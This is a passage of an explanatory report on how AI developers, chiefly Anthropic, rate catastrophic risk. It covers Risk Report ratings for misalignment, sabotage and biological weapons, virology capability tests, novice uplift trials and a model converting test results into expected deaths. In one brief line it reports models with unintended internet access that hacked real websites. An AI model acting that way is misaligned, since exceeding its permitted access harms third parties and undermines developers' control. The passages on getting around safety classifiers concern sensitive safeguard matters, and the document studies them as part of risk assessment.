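The policy also requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. These reports contain the most detailed public account of how the company judges risk, but they use the policy's definition of catastrophe, not California's. They also have no separate threat model for cyberattacks, one of the main ways a model might exceed the $1 billion threshold. A rating of "low" in a Risk Report therefore doesn't establish that the company's models fall below the legal thresholds.

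### The ratings of February 2026

The first of these, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February and focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. It covered four threats and rated each in words. Anthropic published the next full report in August, and the table gives its ratings as they appear in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* and in a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

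| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or other harm by a misaligned model | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible (biological risk as a whole) |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low but not negligible (biological risk as a whole) |

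For automated research, Anthropic said in February that the probabilities were difficult to assess and that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood. It rated the risk "very low" because it believed that Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of its researchers. But the model scored 0.613 on an internal research test, just above the 0.6 limit that Anthropic had set for ruling out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The company then relied partly on a survey of 16 technical staff. None thought it more likely than not that the model could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

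In an earlier decision on biological weapons, Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 even though the result was below the level it had associated with them. People who used the model in a trial scored 2.53 times as high on a planning task as people with only the internet, and the level was 2.8. Anthropic applied the safeguards because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. It did not treat the preset score as decisive for Opus 4.6 either, since it did not conclude that the model had the ability even though the score was above the limit.

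Anthropic gives three reasons why evaluation scores are hard to convert into estimates of real danger. It does not know how skilled attackers would be. Experts disagree about how much practical experience matters in making a weapon. The tests also have to use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. The company cites a preliminary analysis suggesting that AI could materially raise the likelihood of attacks, but adds that current methods leave much uncertainty.

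Anthropic's rating for known weapons depends heavily on safeguards, especially classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic had earlier predicted that effective, publicly known ways around the classifiers would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By February it knew of none that had been available in more than six months. This estimate covers only one step between model and harm, and the report does not combine it with estimates for the other steps, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

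In the section on sabotage, Anthropic gives priority to forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a later global catastrophe by 50% or more. The 50% is relative, so it could mean an increase from 1% to 1.5%, or from 20% to 30%. Without a starting probability, nobody can convert the figure into expected harm. Anthropic says in a footnote that it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage when choosing which threats to study, but it doesn't give any of them there.

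Anthropic concluded from these ratings that continuing to develop and deploy its models passed a "societal cost-benefit test". Like the test in the federal FRONTIER Act, this test has no common unit for benefits and risks. The company only lists the benefits of its position, such as safety research and advice to policymakers.

In a May 2026 external review, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported one of its "very low" ratings.

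### Why the ratings rose by August

Anthropic published the August report on the 14th, covering the period up to 15 July. The company raised its rating for misalignment, the threat that a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". According to Mowshowitz, it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. At Anthropic, a retrospective review had found 141,006 test runs in which a model had unintended access to the internet, including three incidents where it hacked real websites.

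Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low" but that it had chosen "low" because it had become less certain. The rating therefore combines how likely the company thinks the harm is with how sure it is of that estimate. When the rating goes from "very low" to "low", a reader who sees only the ratings can't tell which of the two changed. With a numerical estimate, Anthropic could have kept the same central figure and widened the range around it.

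The rating for automated research also rose. Anthropic had introduced a test of whether models could find the causes of technical problems that its staff had already solved. An unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, below the 85% that the company associates with a model able to replace its research staff. Mowshowitz reports that many engineers now thought models might fully replace junior employees within several months, whereas nobody in the February survey had thought so. Axios quotes a passage about Model 2 in which Anthropic says it is less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests no longer register improvements.

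Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2 outside the company but uses it internally, after a short review and a limited trial in places with better controls. Internal use still falls within SB 53's definition.

Anthropic revised its February verdict on chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low" because of a gap in its safeguards, not because of model capabilities. The Next Web reports that Anthropic discovered its blocking classifiers had not run on some contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The traffic carried an "internal use" label, and the gap affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to Mowshowitz.

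That correction shows a weakness in any estimate made before release, whether in words or numbers. In February, Anthropic had tested its models and classifiers but did not know that the classifiers were switched off for part of its traffic. A numerical risk model would have contained the same mistake, but it would also have included an explicit figure for how much traffic the classifiers covered. Anthropic could then have changed that figure and published the effect on the result.

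### Whether any rating has a number behind it

The August report comes closer to a risk model than the February one. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report defines misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic breaks each part of this risk into the probability that misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that gets past safeguards. Murray and colleagues use much the same product of terms for cyberattacks.

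But Anthropic describes the terms in words. It argues that one kind of misalignment is "very unlikely", that the expected harm from another is "low", and that safeguards are "likely" or "somewhat likely" to prevent the damage. These phrases can't be multiplied. If "very unlikely" means 5%, the result is 50 times as high as if it means 0.1%. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but says he does not know how anyone would calculate it.

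The section on new biological weapons contains probabilities. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimates a 1–10% chance that each threat actor makes an attempt, a 1–10% chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then releases it, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying the three ranges gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Mowshowitz reports overall estimates of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten actors.

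The top of that range is equivalent to 0.2% a year, for a harm far greater than 50 deaths. The estimate covers the event as a whole, not just the part that Anthropic's models would cause. Mowshowitz asks whether the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps, and he does not connect these figures to a model's test results.

Anthropic also observes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. Its February report cites an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion, and 1% of that is $160 billion. By the same arithmetic, a 0.2% chance corresponds to $32 billion a year. The company's models may account for only a small part of that $32 billion, but readers can't tell from the word "low" whether the part is a thousandth, or $32 million a year, or a half, or $16 billion.

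### The case for words and the case for numbers

Developers' strongest reason for using words instead of numbers is that they have no numbers they trust. Anthropic's staff could not agree on the likelihood of automated research, and a single published figure would have hidden that disagreement. Anthropic also says that AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous. It would rather require a convincing argument without specifying its form.

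Capability tiers are also quicker to apply than risk estimates. OpenAI says it now releases models so often that it needs evaluations it can run quickly, with occasional slower investigations to check them. Asking expert panels to estimate attack rates and casualties for every new model would take much longer. Developers who promise more precision than they can deliver might also later abandon the promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

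Critics reply that undefined words let the company reach almost any verdict. Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium". Based on the same report, he leaned towards "medium" for misalignment where Anthropic chose "low". Without definitions, no evidence could show which rating is right.

Thresholds based on described capabilities can also change. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way around it. He thinks companies should honour their thresholds even then, because that is why they set them in advance. Anthropic revised its policy three times between 2 April and 26 May 2026, and the last revision changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 followed in July. Some of these changes may be improvements, but frequent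 revision makes it harder to hold a company to what it said before it knew its test results.

Independent checks could make up for some of this vagueness, but they remain limited. GovAI values the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has had the power to request an external review of a Risk Report. According to Mowshowitz, it did not request one for the August report.

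The need for such checks grows as models pass the earlier thresholds. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the later model Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. For those weapons, release now depends on whether the safeguards work, while for new weapons it depends on whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. The reviewers want Anthropic to develop new tests of this ability with third parties, run more trials with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

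Numbers make it easier to see where people disagree, although they would not remove the uncertainty. The two ends of Anthropic's range for new biological weapons differ by a factor of 400. Mowshowitz could dispute individual inputs to that estimate, whereas on misalignment he could say only that many of the arguments seemed weak. He thinks 1–10% is too low for the chance of an attempt if the actors include large states that expect to succeed, and that 5–20% per decade is far too low for the chance of release. Other experts could examine those two figures and recalculate the result.

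## What do capability tests and uplift trials measure?

Anthropic and OpenAI judge the danger from biological weapons largely by capability evaluations, which score a model's own answers, and uplift studies, which score people who use the model. AI models now outscore virologists on written tests of laboratory know-how, but in the largest public laboratory trial, in mid-2025, novices with AI models completed the work about as often as novices with only the internet.

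### Why low scores are more informative than high ones

Suppose a model could help a novice make a particular weapon only if it could solve practical laboratory problems. If the model fails at those problems, testers can rule out that kind of help without studying anything else. If it succeeds, the novice might still fail, because they would also need to obtain materials, do the work by hand and notice when something had gone wrong. A high score is therefore a reason to look for more evidence, or to add safeguards without waiting for it, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

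Even a low score is reassuring only if the test measures the model's full capability, and refusals can prevent this. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models before release, found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions in a test about especially dangerous pathogens. On the few it answered, it did better than OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.5, although those questions may have been easier. Counting refusals as wrong answers would have given the model a low score, even though someone who got around its refusals might have obtained many correct answers. For the same reason, Anthropic took several scores for Claude Mythos 5.1 (system card dated September 2026) from an earlier version with its safeguards removed.

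Developers treat scores as a lower bound on what later users with better tools or more time may get from a model, but this bound applies only to the test's own tasks. A score of 60% suggests that the model can solve at least 60% of such questions, but it doesn't set a minimum for how much the model helps a person. Someone who doesn't know what to ask, or can't recognise a wrong answer, may get much less from it than the testers did.

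### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has become a standard test of this kind. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology experiments, some with images. Test-takers must pick out every correct statement from a list. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the human experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except AI and their colleagues. The experts averaged about 22%.

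| Test-taker | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Human virologists, average | – | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% |

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had beaten the median expert on the VCT in February 2024. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 was outperforming every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that GPT-5.6 Sol did the same on all four of the organisation's knowledge tests. Models still get more than 40% of VCT questions wrong, so their scores can rise further. But comparison with experts no longer distinguishes leading models from one another, and it is hard to know what an increase from 52%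 to 58% means in practice when no expert has scored that high.

Small differences in score may mean nothing. After Anthropic updated the software it uses to run the test, Claude Mythos 5 scored 59% and Claude Opus 5 scored 55%. On the old version the order was reversed, with 56% for Mythos 5 and 59% for Opus 5. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. The answer key is also uncertain, because each answer represents the consensus of only a few virologists, as SecureBio acknowledges. A model could lose marks for a sound answer that the panel didn't choose, so even a perfect virologist might not score 100%.

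On other tests, models score closer to the maximum. *Section 2*, a summary of the risk evaluations in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores of 0.79 to 1.00 for several models on long virology planning tasks. Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. It describes Mythos 5.1 as generally more capable than its predecessors, but that model scored 0.81 and 0.87, within the range that models had already covered in April.

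Once most models pass a test, it can no longer rule out danger or show whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one. Anthropic concluded from its tests on known biological weapons only that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" the relevant capability threshold, which it had already assumed about earlier models.

Anthropic also plans to retire a DNA design test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work. The automated scoring could pass designs that would fail biologically and reject others that might succeed.

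Newer tests come closer to real research. *ABC-Bench* (2026) argues that question-and-answer tests show that a model has expert knowledge, but not whether it can use that knowledge in multi-step work. Its tasks require models to use software and write code, and the leading models match or exceed human experts on them. In one check, a model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that tests built from images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. But in tests like these the model works without a novice, so they can't measure how much a novice would gain from using it.

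### The Active Site trial

When the research organisation Active Site began its trial in June 2025, OpenAI's o3 model already outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. According to METR (2026), it was unclear at the time whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not do without it.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. After giving everyone four hours of training in using AI, they randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

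The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks. Together, these imitated the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions and let them try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three central tasks, or "core sequence". Few people in either group did.

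| Measure | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, observed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Core sequence, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) |
| "Typical" task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI access made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur by chance about 76% of the time. The trial therefore gave no evidence that models helped novices complete the core sequence.

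The trial gave only weak evidence that the models did not help, because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculated that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If the internet group's true success rate were exactly the 6.6% observed, the interval for the observed ratio would allow a success rate with models of anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

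Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI access made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Given the assumptions of the analysis, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62.

That interval makes a fivefold or tenfold improvement unlikely. It is consistent with a doubling, no effect, or AI access making novices about a quarter less likely to succeed. The researchers put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people completed the tasks, and it depends on assumptions about how similar the tasks are, so it is weaker evidence than a clear result on the main outcome would have been. The estimate also covers only one task. The pooled figure for the core sequence is slightly lower and equally uncertain, but it is a better starting point for estimating the effect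 on a whole attempt.

Models did seem to help people get further. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. On one, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This partial progress could matter for risk, because a determined person might have more than eight weeks.

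Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the results give "some confidence there was not a large effect". That conclusion is reasonable for the models and novices in the trial if "large" means well above a doubling. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate of the risk from frontier models.

### Novices at a computer

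In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported much larger gains with models from roughly the same period. Their participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments and worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems without entering a laboratory. They had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between having and not having access to AI models. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience worked on coding and longer problems, and most did only one task, either with or without models. All participants could search the web in both conditions.

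In Zhang and colleagues' study, accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or about 3.5 times. The paper describes people with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in each condition. The 3.5 figure is fairer to compare with Active Site's 1.42, which is also a ratio of success rates.

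On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. The higher score was above the expert average, though they still got most questions wrong. Novices with models also often did worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, for example, people with models scored 25.3% and the best model scored 49.2%. Many participants apparently failed to get the models' best answers or did not trust them when they did.

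People did no better with models on one set of tasks, a long virology problem. Those without models scored 58.2% and those with them scored 53.4%, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models didn't help because everyone had been given the key scientific paper and didn't have to search for it. The result is hard to interpret, since some models refused to help and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions. But it suggests that models may help less when people already have a good document than when they would otherwise have to search the internet.

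The study has other weaknesses. Some of the biology novices had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, so they may not have been novices in AI. A few participants found some of the questions posted online. The group of ten was small, though each person answered many questions. These problems make the exact figure uncertain, but they seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 5% and 17%.

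### A small pilot at Los Alamos

A third study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day biology procedure. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

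On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. With groups this small, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with the model had succeeded, but the paper reports both two and three successes for the group without it. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates do not measure what people could have done without that help.

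The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features, and its answers frequently included an instruction to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model did not make this mistake, but some volunteers found that reading its long answers slowed their work.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also explain why it is difficult to choose a good task. If most people can finish it without AI, a model has little room to help. Their own procedure turned out to be too easy, while Active Site's core sequence was so hard that almost nobody in either group finished it. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should stop relying on statistical significance and instead record in detail where people fail and how they use the model. This would help explain how uplift happens, but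 a risk model also needs a reasonably precise success rate, and a detailed description of ten people can't provide one.

### Why the laboratory results were less dramatic

It is easier to ask a model about a written test question than about a laboratory problem, because an expert has already identified the problem in the question and described it in technical language. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge the model's answer. Hong and colleagues think this may explain part of the difference. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure is more useful than reading about it. A laboratory task also involves many steps, and one mistake can undo the rest, while a wrong answer on a written test affects only one question.

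People often attribute the gap to tacit knowledge, the practical skill and judgement that is hard to put into words. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term covers very different abilities, from basic manual techniques that take days or weeks to learn to diagnosing unfamiliar failures, which can take years. They think biosecurity professionals rely too much on novices lacking the easier skills for protection. The Active Site results partly support this view, since more than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult. But basic skill was not enough to complete the core sequence.

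Wrong advice from the models was another obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It looked at a task in which participants first had to choose components and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right components, but only 12 went on to complete the task, which made hands-on work look like the main difficulty.

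The notebooks, however, showed that many of the 56 had requested several components and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right components and the right method in their last attempt. The 12 who succeeded were 21% of all participants but 41% of those 29. The success rate for an average novice with the right components and method could be lower than 41%, because people who made the right choices may also have been better at the practical work. Still, many participants had failed at choosing components or a method, the kind of problem on which models were supposed to be strong.

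Better models might not change the trial's result much if manual skill was the main barrier, but its result may already be out of date if wrong advice was a large part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle poorly written questions better. They expect that new trials could show greater uplift.

The benefit may also depend on how much users already know. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that users with basic university training may gain more than complete novices because they ask more precise questions and can better evaluate the answers. Active Site found no sign that prior biology experience changed the benefit, but it could check this on only one task, and nearly all its participants had very little experience.

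### Trials with 2026 models

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work. The newer public results come mainly from developers' system cards and are about written plans.

In April 2026, Anthropic ran a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in which people wrote virology protocols. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the model working as an agent (*Section 2*). People who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, versus 6.6 for people who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model therefore seems to have helped more, but a protocol with four critical failures would probably not work. Nobody tried to carry out the protocols, so the trial could not show whether practical work would have exposed further mistakes or let people correct them.

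By September, Anthropic was focusing on whether a model could replace rare experts. In its exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and three had more general microbiologists. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the judges could not reliably tell their plans apart from the others. Every team had the model, so the exercise compared specialists with generalists and did not measure how much either group gained from AI.

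Seven of the nine participants believed they could not have completed the task without the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes similar results from Anthropic's November exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, thought the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. Judges estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

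These estimates are weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group. In the Active Site trial, people without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. Participants' impressions can therefore differ from what they would find if they tried the alternative. The judges' estimates in working days avoid this problem but still depend on guesses about how people would have worked without AI.

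Expert reviewers have rated the latest models below the best specialists. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to score the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). The median score from biologists was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower. Reviewers complained of overconfident plans, wrong calculations and few original ideas. Users who knew enough to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, which fits one explanation for novices' poor results.

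Anthropic may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because it thinks the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. It already assumes that its leading models can significantly help people with basic training, so another trial with them would rarely change its decision about safeguards. But the size of that help still matters for estimating deaths, and it goes unmeasured when Anthropic assumes that a model has crossed a capability threshold instead of running a trial.

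### What a trial leaves unmeasured

Even a much larger trial with current models would supply only part of a risk estimate. Like benchmarks, trials can't show how many people would attempt an attack, because the participants have agreed to do an assigned task. Trials also measure success over a fixed period with a fixed amount of support, whereas a real attacker might give up after a week or keep going for years.

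The setting removes other obstacles too. Active Site gave participants an equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, so it did not test whether they could obtain the materials themselves. Participants also had no reason to hide what they were doing. A real attacker could attract attention from suppliers, colleagues or the police, and a developer might notice suspicious requests and close the account. Zhang and colleagues reported that 89.6% of people with access to models showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards, but this figure only covers whether the models answered and doesn't measure whether anyone would have investigated the user afterwards.

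For these reasons, the effect on real attacks could be quite different from the effect in a trial. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

The trials also use harmless substitutes and define success as meeting a laboratory standard. That standard doesn't measure how many people a dangerous version would reach, how easily it would spread or how quickly doctors would respond. A trial could therefore count two projects as successes even if the dangerous version of one would have injured nobody and that of the other would have killed thousands.

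## Can biological test results be converted into expected deaths?

Few researchers have tried to turn biological test results into an estimate of deaths. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did so for one scenario, an epidemic started by a lone attacker. He assumed that a trial had found that models raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and that models could also help them plan an attack. He estimated that, without further safeguards, the yearly probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

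Only one of the numbers behind that estimate comes directly from the trial result. Many of the others are judgements about things no AI test measures, such as how many people would want to start an epidemic.

### The scenario and its six factors

Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, defines a lone attacker as one person, or a group of up to five, not acting for a state or a terrorist organisation. He defines an epidemic as a spreading disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He chose this combination because epidemics can kill far more people than most other attacks. Lone attackers are also among the least able to succeed today, so AI could increase their chances by more. Because the scenario excludes states, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person, he suggests treating the result as a lower bound on total biological risk.

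His model is a longer version of the product of frequency, probability and harm that Murray and colleagues use:

**expected deaths per year = people with the means × laboratory success × operational success × intent × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic**

He estimates the first four factors separately for three groups: biologists with laboratory PhDs, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"), and everyone else.

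| Factor | Baseline estimate (PhDs; science graduates; others) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Education and wealth statistics |
| Laboratory success | 20%; 1%; 0.05% | Expert survey, interviews, an earlier estimate |
| Operational success | 65%; 26%; 26% | Records of past plots, expert survey |
| Intent, per million people per year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | Case studies, rates of other violence |
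| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% for all groups | Private conversations with experts, an earlier risk assessment |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million for all groups | Records of natural epidemics |

Operational success covers everything outside the laboratory work, including obtaining materials and escaping detection. The summary tables in Righetti's report label this factor as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", which is the reverse of what the body text describes. The body text must be right, since the formula multiplies by the factor as a success rate. The numbers also vary within the report. The executive summary gives 67% for PhDs and 33% for the other groups, and Righetti writes in one passage that he raised his estimate for novices to 50%, but the table after it gives 26%.

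### Where the numbers came from

The evidence is best for the number of people with the necessary training and money, and for the size of epidemics. Righetti counted US degrees from official statistics, reduced the total to allow for outdated training and for people who couldn't afford a laboratory, and scaled the result up to the world. He estimated deaths from studies of natural epidemics, because no terrorist has yet caused one. But the average depends on extremely rare disasters. Most of his sources imply 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people reduces this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

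Laboratory success was harder to estimate. Righetti found only one explicit published estimate, a 0–5% chance for novices and 55–75% for highly skilled individuals. Some experts he interviewed thought even a biologist with a PhD would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. He therefore relied heavily on a Forecasting Research Institute survey, whose median answers implied about an 11% chance of success for PhDs and 1% for science graduates.

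Success also depends on how long an attacker keeps trying. Righetti looked at how long past terrorists spent preparing, then checked the pattern against data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He concluded that about half of attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those willing to spend one month, about 16% would last six. Yet the survey answers implied that about 85% of successes among science graduates would come from people who kept trying for at least six months. To raise the overall success rate much, a model would therefore have to help novices succeed within three to six months, before most of them give up.

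To estimate the chance of operational success, Righetti used a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 45% succeeded, but only 26% of those by individuals did. He also considered plots against US presidents and 23 high-value heists, of which only five failed. These comparisons are loose, and databases of plots probably miss many failures. He adjusted the general estimate upwards because he reasoned that anyone capable of the laboratory work would probably be better than average at the rest.

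The evidence is among the weakest for intent, meaning how often people attempt an attack. Historical cases suggested about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates per year, while a comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents suggested about 0.1. Righetti chose 0.03, with a 90% range from 0.003 to 0.3. The true rate could be higher still if public records miss most attempts. For one toxin, these records imply about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, but some experts believed the real number was above 10.

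Readers are least able to check the estimated chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. Righetti withheld some of his reasoning because it was sensitive. He gave the survey little weight on this question because the answers fell into two clusters that were far apart.

### How the simulation works

To show how these uncertainties combine, Righetti ran 100,000 simulations. Each one drew a value for every factor from its range, with likely values drawn more often. It then multiplied the values for each group of people and added up the results. The median total is the headline estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% range.

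The baseline of 2,000 expected deaths is therefore the median of the simulations' yearly averages. The mean would be higher because the results extend much further above the median than below it, and a regulator interested in expected harm in the strict sense would want the mean. Using the median is also one reason why multiplying the rounded figures in the table doesn't reproduce the published totals.

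The model doesn't formally link the factors, although Righetti adjusts some of them by judgement. The links could matter a great deal. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised laboratory success among science graduates to 10%, and below 33,000 when he instead raised their intent to one per million. When he raised both, expected deaths exceeded 100,000.

### What happens if models pass the thresholds

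Righetti's scenario starts with two hypothetical trial results. In the laboratory trial, 100 science graduates have three months and $100,000 to make a virus of roughly influenza's complexity. Fifty of them can use the best models of early 2026, without refusals, and the other 50 can use the internet and models from 2023. The success rate is 10 percentage points higher with the newer models, for instance 11% instead of 1%. That is a difference of only about five people, so he also assumes that another team has replicated the result.

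In the planning trial, science graduates used models to write an attack plan, and judges chosen by the US national security community gave the plans an average of 7 out of 9. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet scored about 3.5.

The laboratory result directly raises one number in the model, the success rate of science graduates. Righetti also assumes that the success rate doubles to 40% for PhDs and rises to 1% for people without science degrees, because AI models good enough to help graduates would probably help others too. He assumes that intent doubles in both groups without PhDs, since people may be more willing to try something that looks achievable.

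The planning result does not change any number in Righetti's estimate. Better plans should raise operational success, but he had already set that rate high because he expected only unusually capable people to get through the laboratory stage. If models help less capable people get through, that reason for a high rate weakens. He assumes this roughly cancels the benefit of better plans.

With these changes, the estimated number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, partly because most of the additional people belong to groups with lower intent. The table shows these results and those from the people who reviewed the model, with 90% ranges.

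| Estimate | Righetti, baseline | Righetti, with AI help | Reviewers, baseline | Reviewers, with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

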